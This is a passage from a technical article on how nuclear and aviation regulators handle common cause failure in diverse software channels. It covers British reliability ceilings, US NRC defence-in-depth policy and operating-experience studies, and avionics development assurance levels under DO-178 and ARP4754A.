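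A small model shows what such a limit does to a calculation. Suppose that n channels each have a pfd of p, that some common cause defeats all of them with probability c, and that their other failures are independent. Then, approximately,

P(all fail) = c + (p − c)ⁿ

The table gives the results for channels with a pfd of 10⁻³.

| Number of channels | Multiplication alone | c = 10⁻⁵ | c = 10⁻⁴ | c = 10⁻³ |
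|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻¹² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |

Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities makes each new channel appear to cut the probability of system failure a thousandfold, but once the model includes a common cause, the third and fourth channels reduce it almost no further. If c is 10⁻³, even the second channel adds nothing, because whenever one channel fails, they all fail.

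When a plant needs more reliability than the limit allows, ONR expects the operator to provide at least two independent safety measures. Adding more channels of the same kind would not help, for the reason shown in the table.

An operator can claim the figure a ceiling allows only by showing that the software deserves it. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification* (Guerra and Sheridan, 2014) describes the two "legs" of evidence that British practice requires. One leg is production excellence, which means good design practice, quality assurance and a test programme that checks every function of the system. The other is independent confidence-building, in which people who do not work for the supplier examine the finished software and how it was tested. If the assessors find a weakness in production, the operator has to add measures that address it. Both legs concern the quality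 of one system, so completing them for each of two channels would not show how often the channels fail together.

### The two-channel shutdown system under these limits

The owner of the shutdown system described earlier has two programs, each with a pfd of 10⁻³, and wants to claim 10⁻⁶ for the pair. Neither program's figure is close to the 10⁻⁴ level that calls for caution. If the evidence for each program is good, the regulator's doubts will be about the claim for the pair.

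Suppose channel A trips the reactor on high temperature, channel B trips it on high pressure, and different teams wrote the programs. The owner has then followed some of the most important items on the Task Force's list. But suppose also that both teams used the same compiler and one contractor tested both programs. The owner has to justify each shared element, and the recommended practice is to lower a claim of very high reliability because of them.

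In Britain the claim for the pair could not normally be better than 10⁻⁵, even if the inspector accepted that the system was simple. If the inspector thought 10⁻⁴ more suitable for two complex programs, the second channel would improve the claim by a factor of ten, whereas multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities would improve it by a factor of a thousand. If the limit were 10⁻³, the second channel would add no numerical credit, although it might still prevent an accident.

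If coolant flow is lost once in ten years, a pfd limit of 10⁻⁴ gives 10⁻⁵ unprotected events a year, a hundred times the cut-off of 10⁻⁷. The Task Force requires operators to assess how sensitive the plant's risk is to changes in the reliability targets, and in this example the risk is proportional to the pfd. An owner who relied on 10⁻⁶ would only just reach the cut-off, with no margin for being wrong about independence.

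The owner could add a hardwired backup with a pfd of 10⁻². If it failed independently of the two computers, the frequency would fall to

10⁻¹ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ a year

The owner could instead replace the second program with a hardwired system that has a pfd of 10⁻³, which gives the same result. This may well be cheaper than developing and justifying two complex programs.

Both calculations multiply failure probabilities, which the ceiling was supposed to prevent, but their arguments for independence differ. A relay circuit and a computer program share no code, compiler or operating system, and the circuit is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. They can still share a mistake, however. If the accident analysis gives the wrong trip temperature, both systems will be set to trip at the wrong temperature. The owner therefore needs to examine shared requirements and sensors before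 multiplying the probabilities, even when one system has no software.

### The UK EPR

Britain's assessment of the EPR, a large pressurised water reactor, shows how these arguments can change a design. EDF and Areva, the companies behind it, submitted the reactor for Generic Design Assessment, a process introduced in 2007 that lets regulators examine a design before construction begins, when changes are much cheaper.

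The companies proposed to run most of the reactor's control and protection on two different computer platforms. Areva's Teleperm XS would run the main protection system, and Siemens's SPPA-T2000 would run much of the normal control and some safety functions. The design already had some diversity, because the platforms had different hardware and software. But they exchanged a great deal of information, and there was no simple backup system if both failed.

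In November 2009, regulators in Britain, France and Finland, who were examining versions of the same design, jointly objected that the safety systems were not independent enough of the control systems because the connections between them were so many and so complex. A protection system is there partly to protect the plant when the control system fails, so one failure should not disable both. The regulators asked the companies to improve the design.

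For the British version, EDF and Areva agreed to add a non-computerised safety system that could shut down the reactor and start essential protection if the computer-based systems failed. When the British regulator gave the design interim acceptance in December 2011, it still wanted detailed design information about the new system. It gave full acceptance a year later, after the companies had dealt with this and the other outstanding issues.

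Britain had already applied the idea at Sizewell B, which began operating in 1995. The plant has a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary one that uses magnetic logic instead of software.

Competent regulators have disagreed about whether much the same pair of computer platforms is diverse enough for the EPR. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 also has a hardwired backup, but France accepted Flamanville 3 without a system like the British one, relying on the differences between the two platforms. The British decision required the companies to add a system, but the safety case no longer depended on showing that two complex platforms would not fail together.

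### Whether the ceilings are arbitrary

An engineer could fairly object that these limits are all round powers of ten, and that nobody has measured a common cause failure rate of 10⁻⁵ for software. The same limit may apply to two excellent programs as to two adequate ones, so a company that spends more on making its programs different may get no extra credit. ONR's choice between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ for a complex system also changes the claim tenfold.

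A ceiling can be too generous as well. If a mistake in the shared specification affects one demand in a thousand, the pair's pfd is at least 10⁻³. An owner who has claimed 10⁻⁴ because the regulator normally allows that figure has then understated the pfd by at least a factor of ten. Engineers with no better number may be tempted to use the limit as an estimate.

Regulators answer the charge of arbitrariness largely by admitting that they use judgement. ONR bases its limit on the data and methods now available, and allows for a stronger case. The Task Force similarly expects its guidance on diversity to change as research improves. The figures below a ceiling also rest on judgement. Guerra and Sheridan point out that it is often infeasible to justify a link between the development techniques a standard prescribes and the resulting system's failure rate.

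The two possible errors also differ in severity. If the ceiling is too strict, the owner pays for a backup that the plant did not need. If there is no ceiling and the channels are less independent than the owner believes, the plant may be hundreds of times less safe than the owner claims in its safety case, and years of successful operation would probably not reveal it. An unnecessary backup needs maintenance and may shut the reactor down by mistake, but a simple one adds much less risk of this kind than another complex computer. This is a good argument for having some ceiling, but a much weaker one for setting it at 10⁻⁴ rather than, say, 3 × 10⁻⁴.

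ONR may soon stop publishing the 10⁻⁵ figure in its principles. In its July 2026 draft, the principle on common cause failure has no number. ONR still states that the possibility of common cause failure limits overall reliability, and still expects additional independent safety measures where a system falls short. The draft also allows designers to use diverse systems to reduce the reliability target for each, provided that they can demonstrate that the systems do not share systematic faults.

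In its consultation document, ONR (2026) says it wants shorter principles that set goals without prescribing detailed methods, but gives no specific reason for dropping this figure. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR plans to publish the final version by the end of the year. If it adopts the draft unchanged, an operator with a strong case will have more freedom to argue for its own figure, but designers will have less warning of what an inspector is likely to accept. For computer-based systems, designers would still have the 10⁻⁴ limit in ONR's separate guide for inspectors.

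## United States nuclear practice: assume the common failure happens

The NRC sets no limit on the pfd of a pair of digital channels because it does not normally need that figure. It asks applicants to assume that a hidden design error has disabled all the redundant channels at once, and to show that the plant would still withstand each event in its accident analysis. British regulators reduce the numerical credit for a second channel, whereas an American applicant who makes the NRC's assumption gets no credit for that channel and needs none if something else would protect the plant.

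The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guidance its staff use to review digital systems, explains that reviewers assume the common failure happens because traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely it is, but engineers can work out its consequences. For example, nobody knows how often two programs will mishandle the same loss of coolant flow, but engineers can calculate how hot the fuel will get if neither program reacts.

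### From SECY-93-087 to the four points

American regulators worried about common failures before reactors had digital protection systems. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for such failures. Two years later, the Commission told applicants in its General Design Criteria to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" and to use techniques such as functional diversity as far as practical.

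Computers made the problem harder, because redundant channels now ran copies of one program. In April 1993 the NRC's staff proposed a policy in a paper, SECY-93-087, and the agency's governing Commission approved a modified version that July. The Commission classed common failures of digital systems as "beyond design-basis" events, which are possible but too unlikely to consider fully in design. Applicants could therefore analyse them with realistic assumptions instead of the pessimistic ones they use for ordinary accidents. If a common failure could disable a safety function, the applicant had to provide a diverse means of protecting the plant.

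This remained the policy for thirty years. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, then asked the Commission on behalf of the staff to let applicants argue from estimates of risk. In some cases they would not have to provide any diverse automatic system. The Commission agreed in May 2023, with edits, in a memorandum known as SRM-SECY-22-0076. The new policy covers every type of nuclear plant and has four points:

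1. The applicant must assess the plant's defence in depth and diversity, in a way that matches the digital system's importance to risk. Defence in depth means successive layers of protection, all of which have to fail before the public comes to harm.
2. The applicant must analyse each postulated common cause failure, using realistic ("best-estimate") methods, a risk-informed approach or both.
3. The applicant must show that each failure is reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that it adds little to the plant's risk. If neither is possible by other measures, the applicant must provide a diverse means of protection.
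4. The main control room must have displays and controls, diverse from the digital system, that let operators start the most important safety functions by hand. An applicant may propose something different if the plant is just as safe.

The staff had written that an assessment "may" show what the third point describes, but the Commission changed "may" to "must", according to the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* (I&C stands for instrumentation and control). The main change since 1993 is that diverse equipment is now one of several acceptable ways to address a common failure, although the NRC still falls back on it.

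### How an assessment works

Branch Technical Position 7-19, now in its ninth revision, tells NRC reviewers how to apply the four points. It does not bind applicants, who can propose other ways to meet the regulations.

A reactor trip system always needs a detailed assessment. The controls for a control-room chiller need a less detailed one, because operators have other ways to deal with the heat and can shut the plant down. If two systems are connected, the applicant has to assess both by the method suited to the more important one.

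The engineers first divide the digital system into blocks. A block is a piece of equipment or software, from a whole computer to a single subroutine, whose internal failures they can credibly assume will not spread beyond it. If the same voting subroutine runs in every channel, one mistake in it can disable every function that uses it.

The engineers then go through the events in the plant's accident analysis one at a time. If the two channels of our shutdown system run the same program and the reactor loses coolant flow, the engineers assume that neither computer releases the control rods. They start from realistic values of power, temperature and flow, and can count on any equipment that the common failure does not affect.

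The result must meet limits on harm. For events expected during the plant's life, any release of radiation must stay within 10% of the applicable dose guideline, and the boundary that holds the reactor's coolant must remain intact. For rarer accidents, the release may reach the full guideline value, but the containment building must remain intact as well.

If the plant would exceed these limits, the applicant can look for a diverse means of protection, such as a separate system the plant may already have for shutting down the reactor after a failed trip. This equipment does not have to be safety-grade if it is good enough to work in the accident conditions. The applicant can also rely on operators if a human factors evaluation shows that they could act correctly in the time available. Their controls should connect downstream of the computers so that the failed program cannot block their commands.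 A sudden loss of flow might leave operators too little time, in which case the applicant would need an automatic backup.

A common fault can also make a system act when it should not. The NRC treats this as the start of an event and does not ask the applicant to assume a second accident at the same time. Such an action can be worse than a failure to act. If one division of the emergency cooling system starts by mistake while the displays show that the whole system has started, operators may need longer to understand what has happened than if nothing had started. A pfd leaves out these failures because it covers only failures on demand.

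If the assessment assumes that both channels fail, writing a different program for channel B does not improve the result. The owner would gain more by spending the same money on a backup that differs from both channels.

The approach is also optimistic about the backup, because reviewers considering a common failure may assume that the diverse blocks work as designed. In effect, this gives the common failure a probability of 1 and failure of the backup a probability of 0. The applicant must document why the backup is unlikely to suffer the same failure, but "unlikely" is not given a number. A backup with a pfd of 10⁻¹ and one with a pfd of 10⁻³ could both pass if reviewers judged them reliable enough.

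### When diversity removes the failure from the assessment

An applicant can avoid the assumption of common failure by showing that the digital system is diverse enough internally. The applicant must meet all five of the NRC's criteria for this.

| Criterion | In the two-channel shutdown system |
|---|---|
| Each diverse part can perform every safety function alone, and the diversity is sufficient to account for spurious operation | Either computer can release the rods, and the owner has considered false trips |
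| The parts do not rely on common components and are not vulnerable to the same common cause failures | The channels have different programs, operating systems and hardware |
| The parts share no resources whose failure could defeat the safety function, and no engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all | The channels have separate power supplies, memory and communications, and different compilers |
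| Each part is reliable and available in the conditions where the plant needs it | Evidence covers each program and its sensors during a loss of coolant |
| Periodic checks confirm that each part still works | Staff test both channels regularly |

A fault in a shared compiler might affect both programs. Sharing a compiler might only lower the claim under the Task Force's guidance, but it could defeat the argument completely under the NRC's third criterion. The owner would then have to change the compiler, find another argument or go back to assuming that both channels fail.

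Applicants who meet the criteria also get more credit than they would in Britain. They can drop the common failure from further consideration, whereas a British operator would normally still have to allow for at least one common failure in 100,000 demands.

The NRC reasons that diverse parts will have different hidden defects, so a failure in one will not cause a failure in another. But Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that unrelated mistakes can make two programs fail on the same demand, which is hard to reconcile with this reasoning. A strict reviewer could use the second criterion to ask about such demands, but most of the examples in the criteria concern shared equipment and tools. If the reviewer is wrong, operators may still be able to protect the plant with the manual controls that the fourth point of the policy requires.

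### Classifying and scoring diversity

To judge whether two systems are different enough, engineers need some way to describe the differences. NUREG/CR-6303, a report published for the NRC in 1994, divides diversity into six types:

- **Design:** different approaches to the same problem, such as analogue circuits and digital computers.
- **Equipment:** different hardware, for example from different manufacturers.
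- **Functional:** different physical actions, such as dropping control rods and injecting a chemical that absorbs neutrons.
- **Human:** different people to design, build and test the systems.
- **Signal:** different measurements, such as temperature and pressure.
- **Software:** different programs, written by different teams, for the same safety goal.

NUREG/CR-6303 draws the boundaries between types of diversity differently from the Task Force. If one channel measures temperature and another measures pressure, the Task Force calls this functional diversity, while NUREG/CR-6303 calls it signal diversity. An applicant who moves a safety case from one country to another therefore has to check how each country defines these terms.

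The classification helps reviewers notice which types of diversity a design lacks. Two programs from different teams have human and software diversity, but if they run on the same model of computer and read the same sensors, they have no equipment or signal diversity. The classification does not measure how much each type is worth.

NUREG/CR-7007, published in 2010, describes baseline combinations of differences that may be enough to deal with common failures, and a way to score a proposed design. The method weights the differences between two systems and combines them into a measure of their diversity. An engineer can use the score to compare designs or to find a weak point in one.

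The NRC warns that this scoring method has not been benchmarked and that applicants should not use it as the sole basis for claiming adequate diversity. A high score shows that two systems differ in many ways that experts consider important. Converting the score into a joint failure rate would require evidence that higher-scoring pairs fail together less often, and by how much. Such data would be scarce, as they are for any attempt to measure joint failures between highly reliable systems.

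### Exhaustive testing and other measures

Applicants can also use testing to remove a common failure from the assessment, but only if they test every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every transition between operating modes. For analogue inputs, the tests must cover the whole operating range and defined values above and below it. The tested system must accurately represent the one the plant will install.

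Few programs are simple enough to test exhaustively. A computer that reads three sensors, each with 4,096 possible values, can receive about 69 billion combinations of readings, and testing them at a thousand a second would take more than two years. Testing every sequence of two successive sets of readings would require about 5 × 10²¹ tests, the square of 69 billion. A small device with a few on–off inputs and very little memory might be simple enough, but a program that uses past temperature and flow readings in its calculations almost certainly would not be. Even exhaustive testing would miss a mistake in the specification.

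The NRC also considers measures other than diversity and testing, and gives the example of a watchdog timer, a simple device that moves the plant's equipment to a safe state if the computer stops sending it a regular signal. The timer must not depend on the software it monitors. It can protect against a mistake that freezes both channels, but probably not against one that makes both programs calculate the wrong temperature while otherwise running normally. The applicant must therefore identify which causes of common failure a measure addresses and explain how it prevents them or limits their effects.

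For less important systems, the NRC accepts a qualitative argument that common failure is sufficiently unlikely, based on the design, the quality of the development process and operating experience. It does not accept such an argument for the reactor trip system.

### Assuming a common failure probability of 1

The 2023 policy lets applicants argue that a common failure would add too little to the plant's risk to matter. They use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that adds up the frequencies of the ways an accident could happen. To find how much a digital common cause failure contributes, they run the model once with the failure absent and once with it certain to occur.

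The NRC regards the failure as not risk significant if it adds fewer than 10⁻⁶ core damage accidents and fewer than 10⁻⁷ large early releases of radiation a year. These limits apply to the plant's added risk, so they do not restrict the pfd an applicant can claim for the digital system.

A simplified calculation shows how demanding the assumption is. Let f be the yearly frequency of events that need the digital system, c the assumed probability of common failure, and q the probability that everything else also fails to prevent core damage. The added risk is

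f × c × q

If the reactor loses coolant flow once every ten years, f is 0.1. The table shows how reliable the rest of the plant must be to keep the added risk below 10⁻⁶ a year.

| Assumed probability of common failure (c) | Remaining protection must fail less often than (q) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ |

If c is 1, the protection that remains when a reactor trip system fails would have to fail less than once in 100,000 demands, which is very hard to show for a single backup. The assumption is much less demanding for a system that the plant rarely needs, or one with several good backups. If a common failure passes the test, the NRC considers ordinary design, verification and validation sufficient.

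Applicants may use a conservative value below 1, but they need a technical basis showing that the plant would still have adequate defence in depth. They also have to examine how the value affects the uncertainty of the risk assessment and whether the conclusion depends on the value chosen. The table suggests that it often will, because reducing c by a factor of 100 reduces the calculated risk by the same factor.

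Applicants choosing a value for q have to account for the failure's other effects. A common fault that disables automatic shutdown may also remove the displays that operators would use to notice the problem. An assessment that treated the operators as unaffected would underestimate q.

If the common failure is risk significant, the applicant can still rely on measures other than diversity, but must justify them more strongly the more risk the failure adds. If the justification is inadequate, the third point of the policy requires a diverse means of protection.

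### Industry's case for other measures

The nuclear industry has long argued that the treatment of common failures discourages plants from replacing old equipment. Thomas and Scarola (2018), in *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, called the qualification of digital systems "a major impediment" to dealing with ageing and obsolete analogue ones. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, similarly described common cause failure in the most important digital safety systems as an issue that must be overcome to modernise existing plants and deploy new reactors (NEI, 2023).

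This argument is partly about safety. The NRC agrees that digital systems bring significant operational and maintenance benefits. If an owner keeps unreliable analogue equipment because it costs too much to prove that the plant could survive a common failure, a rule intended to reduce risk may increase it. The argument does not establish how often this happens, and it cannot show that any particular digital system is safe enough.

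NEI raised several more specific objections when NRC staff drafted the ninth revision of their guidance. The NRC answered them in its *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*.

The sharpest disagreement was over the assumed probability of 1. NEI expected companies to start with this value but did not want it built into the acceptance criteria. Risk assessments already contain other pessimistic assumptions, particularly about fires, and adding this one could distort the results. NEI asked the NRC to accept justified best estimates in such cases.

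The staff refused because they did not think current experience was enough to estimate the probability of a digital common cause failure confidently. They noted that reviewers can accept a conservative value below 1, and said they might consider best estimates if future experience supported them. NEI's concern is reasonable, since a model that greatly exaggerates one risk can draw attention away from others. This is a reason to develop a better estimate, but it does not help to calculate one.

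NEI also objected to the draft's standard for hazard analysis, in which engineers search systematically for ways a system could cause harm. If they find and remove the causes of common failure, a diverse backup might seem unnecessary. The draft would have required independent confirmation that such an analysis was "correct and complete". NEI argued that no ordinary accident analysis has to meet that standard, and proposed that reviewers instead check whether the applicant had considered a sufficient range of hazards.

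The staff replied that plants need defence in depth and diversity because nobody can ensure that a design is completely free of common cause failures. An applicant who wants less of this protection must therefore provide more confidence in the design. The staff nevertheless softened the wording. The final guidance asks applicants to demonstrate that the analysis is "sufficiently correct and complete" and no longer mentions independent confirmation.

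A hazard analysis can deal only with the causes that engineers think of, while a diverse backup may also protect against a cause that nobody anticipated. But the backup adds equipment that can fail or act by mistake, and it may share an unanticipated cause with the main system. Neither side in this exchange had data showing whether the added protection generally outweighs the added risk.

NEI was more successful when it asked for particular changes. The guidance includes the watchdog timer because NEI suggested it, citing a 2014 letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The staff also accepted that a shared power supply need not be a problem if losing power puts the system in a safe state, so the third diversity criterion covers only shared resources whose failure could have serious consequences. However, the staff rejected a request to consider only common failures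 that disable a safety function, because common failures can create other dangers in some designs.

### What operating experience can support

The NRC's refusal to accept best estimates depends on the quality of the available data. In June 2026 the NRC published *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (NUREG/CR-7313), a study by Idaho National Laboratory of whether operating records could supply the missing probabilities.

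The researchers used two databases. The first holds the reports that American plants must send to the NRC after certain failures and other significant events. They searched the reports from 2016 to 2023 for words such as "software" and "digital", then read the 206 that matched. Of all 1,580 reports, 43 concerned failures of digital systems. The researchers classed 23 of these as hardware failures and 20 as software failures. Design and modelling errors caused 45% of the software failures. Digital systems caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor trips.

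The number of reports that involved digital systems rose from five in 2016 to eight in 2023. Their share of all reports rose fourfold, from 1.4% to 5.6%, mostly because the total number of reports fell by more than half.

The second database belongs to the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and includes more routine problems. The researchers found 636 events that potentially involved digital systems among 2,104 records from 1997 to 2023. They classed 489 as hardware failures and 178 as software failures, counting 31 as both. More than half of the events affected radiation monitors or plant process computers, which risk assessments generally leave out. The cause was unknown in 88.5% of the hardware failures and 61.2% of the software failures.

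These figures cannot provide a pfd, because nobody recorded how many demands the software handled correctly. Twenty failures would mean a pfd of one in a thousand over 20,000 demands, but one in a million over 20 million. The industry database records demands and running hours for equipment such as pumps and valves, but not for software. The researchers could use the figures for the equipment that each digital system controls, but this would leave out digital components that never failed.

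NUREG/CR-7313 describes two earlier studies that looked for common cause failures. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, examined events from 1987 to 2006, and Brookhaven National Laboratory examined reports from 2005 to 2016. NUREG/CR-7313 does not count how many of its own events were common cause failures.

| Study | Digital events examined | Common defects or failures |
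|---|---|---|
| EPRI, safety-related systems | 49 | 27 involved a defect present across redundant channels, but none was an actual common cause failure of the whole system |
| EPRI, other systems | 273 | 77 involved common defects |
| Brookhaven, all systems | 97 | 18 were potential or confirmed common cause failures |

EPRI's results for safety-related systems could support either side of the argument. In more than half of the events, several channels had the same defect, which suggests that redundancy often duplicates mistakes. Yet no such defect disabled a whole safety system in twenty years. The only potential software case was a flaw in an automatic self-test that could have blocked emergency cooling signals in certain conditions, but operators could have started the cooling by hand.

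The absence of an actual failure is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the probability of failure is very small, because plants rarely call on their safety systems. EPRI acknowledged that statistically useful data on demands were scarce. It also noted that event databases record failures much more thoroughly than successes, so they can make digital systems look worse than they are.

To get around this problem, EPRI suggested in a 2024 white paper that risk assessments treat 5% of digital component failures as potential common cause failures. Engineers must first have used EPRI's methods to deal with systematic errors and modelled the known dependencies separately. The 5% figure comes from data pooled from several sources. Many engineers would object that a systematic fault is specific to a particular design, so an average from other designs is weak evidence about it.

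The Idaho researchers also distinguish two problems that often share a name. In the first, redundant parts of a digital system fail together, as when both shutdown computers run the same faulty program. Better data on joint failures would help with this problem. In the second, one computer controls several pieces of plant equipment, perhaps in different systems, and a single digital failure disables them all. To address this, engineers need to trace what each computer controls and include those connections in the risk model.

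The researchers recommend that plants start recording demands and running hours for identified digital components, and that the NRC add digital failures to the database it already uses for other equipment. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, July 2026) still describes the reliability of these systems as difficult to quantify, because operating experience is limited and analysts classify failures inconsistently.

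On 5 March 2026 the NRC released two draft volumes titled *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2026). In August it asked for comments on its *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026), which would supplement existing guidance and help reviewers judge all kinds of risk assessments. Drafts and research reports do not change the four points of 2023, which are Commission policy. An applicant must still justify any common failure probability below 1 case by case.

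## Avionics: diversity as added protection, without a failure rate

Civil aviation regulators set very strict numerical safety targets for aircraft, but for software they ask how rigorously the aircraft maker developed it, not how likely it is to fail. An aircraft maker that uses two different programs can sometimes develop one or both of them less rigorously, but regulators do not assign a failure rate to either program or to the pair.

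### Targets for the aircraft, levels for the software

In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition must have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it. If the applicant cannot show that several failures are independent, the FAA counts them as one.

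Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains where the 10⁻⁹ figure comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and none of these 100 conditions should ever occur in the fleet, each has to be rarer than once in 10⁹ hours. Many fleets are now much larger, so the same reasoning would give a stricter figure, but regulators have kept 10⁻⁹.

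Engineers can work towards a hardware failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by combining the known failure rates of the parts. Software has no such known rates, and testing cannot establish them, because a rate that low means one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous running. For complex systems, the FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation.

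RTCA, an American standards body, defined five levels of rigour for software in *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (1992), usually called DO-178B. The level depends on the worst failure condition the software could contribute to. Rushby gives the number of objectives at each level.

| Development assurance level | Worst failure condition | Target per flight hour | DO-178B objectives |
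|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
| D | Minor | No analysis required | 28 |
| E | No safety effect | None | None |

The objectives cover matters such as reviews, tests and records that trace each requirement to the code. DO-178B states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate" and that applicants cannot use levels in a safety assessment as they use hardware failure rates. An engineer therefore cannot conclude from the table that level A software fails less than once in 10⁹ hours.

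RTCA replaced DO-178B with DO-178C in December 2011. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), the new section on choosing a level leaves out the paragraph containing this warning, but the FAA did not expect the change to create extra work for its engineers. Europe's regulator, EASA, also accepts DO-178C. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), EASA expects applicants to satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

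### What DO-178 allows for dissimilar software

DO-178 calls software diversity "multiple-version dissimilar software". According to DO-178B, the degree of dissimilarity, and hence of protection, "is not usually measurable". Developers therefore usually add dissimilar versions for extra protection after meeting the ordinary verification objectives. Ashmore and colleagues report the same position in section 2.4.2 of DO-178C. Both editions also warn that work done before the versions diverge, such as writing shared requirements, can put the same error into all of them.

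The word "usually" leaves some room for credit. Under DO-178B, an applicant may reduce the verification of dissimilar versions after showing that the resulting potential loss of the function is acceptable. This makes sense if a comparator switches the system off when two versions disagree, because a mistake in one version then causes a loss of function instead of a wrong command. The argument would be much easier to make for a convenience feature than for essential flight controls. DO-178C puts its detailed guidance on verifying dissimilar versions among its alternative methods, with separate sections on the versions' independence, source code, processors, tools and simulators.

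A comparator that checks the versions against each other may also disconnect a working system, because two correct programs can briefly give different outputs, for example when one reads a sensor slightly later. Unlike a reactor, which can usually shut down safely after a false alarm, an aircraft in flight still needs its controls.

### How two members can share a catastrophic failure condition

DO-178 describes what developers should do at each level, while ARP4754A, a recommended practice from the engineering society SAE International, explains how to assign the levels. An applicant first identifies each combination of functions or items (pieces of hardware or software) whose errors could together cause a failure condition. If the functions or items in a combination are independent, some of them can have a lower level than the failure condition would otherwise require.

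For a catastrophic condition, at least one member must be at level A or at least two must be at level B, according to a simplified extract from ARP4754A in *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015). *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (Beland, 2008), a Boeing engineer's more detailed presentation from when ARP4754A was still a draft, states that no additional member can be below level C and that every member must also have a level high enough for the harm it could cause alone. For a hazardous condition, the applicant needs one member at B or two at C, with none below D.

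Suppose one computer commands an aircraft's elevator, and an independent monitor disconnects the computer if its command is dangerous. A dangerous command reaches the elevator only if both go wrong, and the result would be catastrophic.

| Command computer | Monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | Permitted |
| B | B | Permitted |
| C | A | Permitted only if the command computer could do no worse than major harm alone |
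| B | C | Refused: neither one A nor two Bs |
| C | C | Refused: neither one A nor two Bs |
| A | D | Refused: the monitor is below C |

The third combination may well fail in practice. If the monitor disconnects a faulty command computer and the pilots then have much less control of the aircraft, the computer's failure is hazardous even though the monitor worked, so the computer would need at least level B.

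Multiplying failure probabilities would permit a different set of combinations. If level C meant a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour, two independent level C members would both fail during a one-hour flight with probability 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the target for catastrophic failures. ARP4754A does not permit that combination. Beland listed improperly linking probabilities to levels among the problems the revision was meant to fix.

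Applicants also cannot apply the rule twice, replacing an A with two Bs and then each B with two Cs, to end up with four Cs. Certification authorities were concerned that the draft would allow this. Beland replied that its text already required the result to include one A or two Bs, however many times an applicant divides a catastrophic function.

Even when two level B items are acceptable, the applicant must still integrate them and develop the overall function at level A. Credit for a second item is therefore limited to one level of rigour, as under IEC 61508, and applies only to part of the work.

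An applicant can also rely on a single level A member, though Beland notes that the authorities may ask for evidence that its development was rigorous enough. Several flight computers can therefore run the same level A program, with rigorous development as the only defence against a mistake in it, whereas the NRC would normally ask what protects the plant when a shared program fails everywhere it runs.

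A simple device can count as level A if engineers have validated its requirements and fully tested or analysed it. An aircraft maker could therefore pair a relay with a level C program, if the program by itself could cause no more than major harm. As in a nuclear plant, a simple second system may be easier to justify than another complex one.

SAE replaced ARP4754A with ARP4754B in December 2023. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, the new version keeps the general principles for assigning levels, but the detailed method has moved to a companion document, ARP4761A. Most current civil programmes still use ARP4754A.

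### Different functions and different designs

Before lowering a level, the applicant has to show which kind of independence the members have. Functional independence means different functions and requirements, which protects against a shared mistake in the requirements or in how people interpret them. Independence of item development means different designs, which protects against shared mistakes in hardware, code, programming languages or tools. Beland stresses that showing one kind does not necessarily show the other.

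For example, wheel brakes and thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway by different means. If losing both would be catastrophic, their functional independence might allow level B for each function. But if both use the same model of computer with the same operating system, that shared item must remain at level A, because one mistake in it could disable both.

The position is reversed if two teams write different programs from a single set of elevator requirements. The programs may qualify for level B if the teams developed them independently, but their shared function, including its requirements, stays at level A. This is essentially N-version programming, which Beland said the draft was not meant to endorse.

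Physical separation does not affect the assigned levels, and neither does separation between an item's developers and its verifiers. Both are useful for other reasons, but two computers in different parts of the aircraft can still contain the same mistake.

Pothon argues that applicants cannot apply the rule for airborne software directly to development tools. Only one program goes into the aircraft, so two code generators do not back each other up in flight. The second generator is useful only if somebody compares its output with the first generator's, so the applicant has to examine whether that comparison would catch an error.

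### The Airbus A320 and Boeing 777

The A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first civil aircraft with a digital electrical flight control system. Ashmore and colleagues describe its two types of computer, the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and the spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). The two types came from different manufacturers and used different processors. Each computer had a control channel and a monitoring channel, and the software differed by both channel and computer type, making four programs in all.

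If the control and monitoring channels disagreed by more than a set amount for long enough, the computer disconnected itself and another took over. One working computer could control the aircraft. Three were enough to meet the safety requirements, and Airbus added a fourth so that an aircraft could take off with one out of service.

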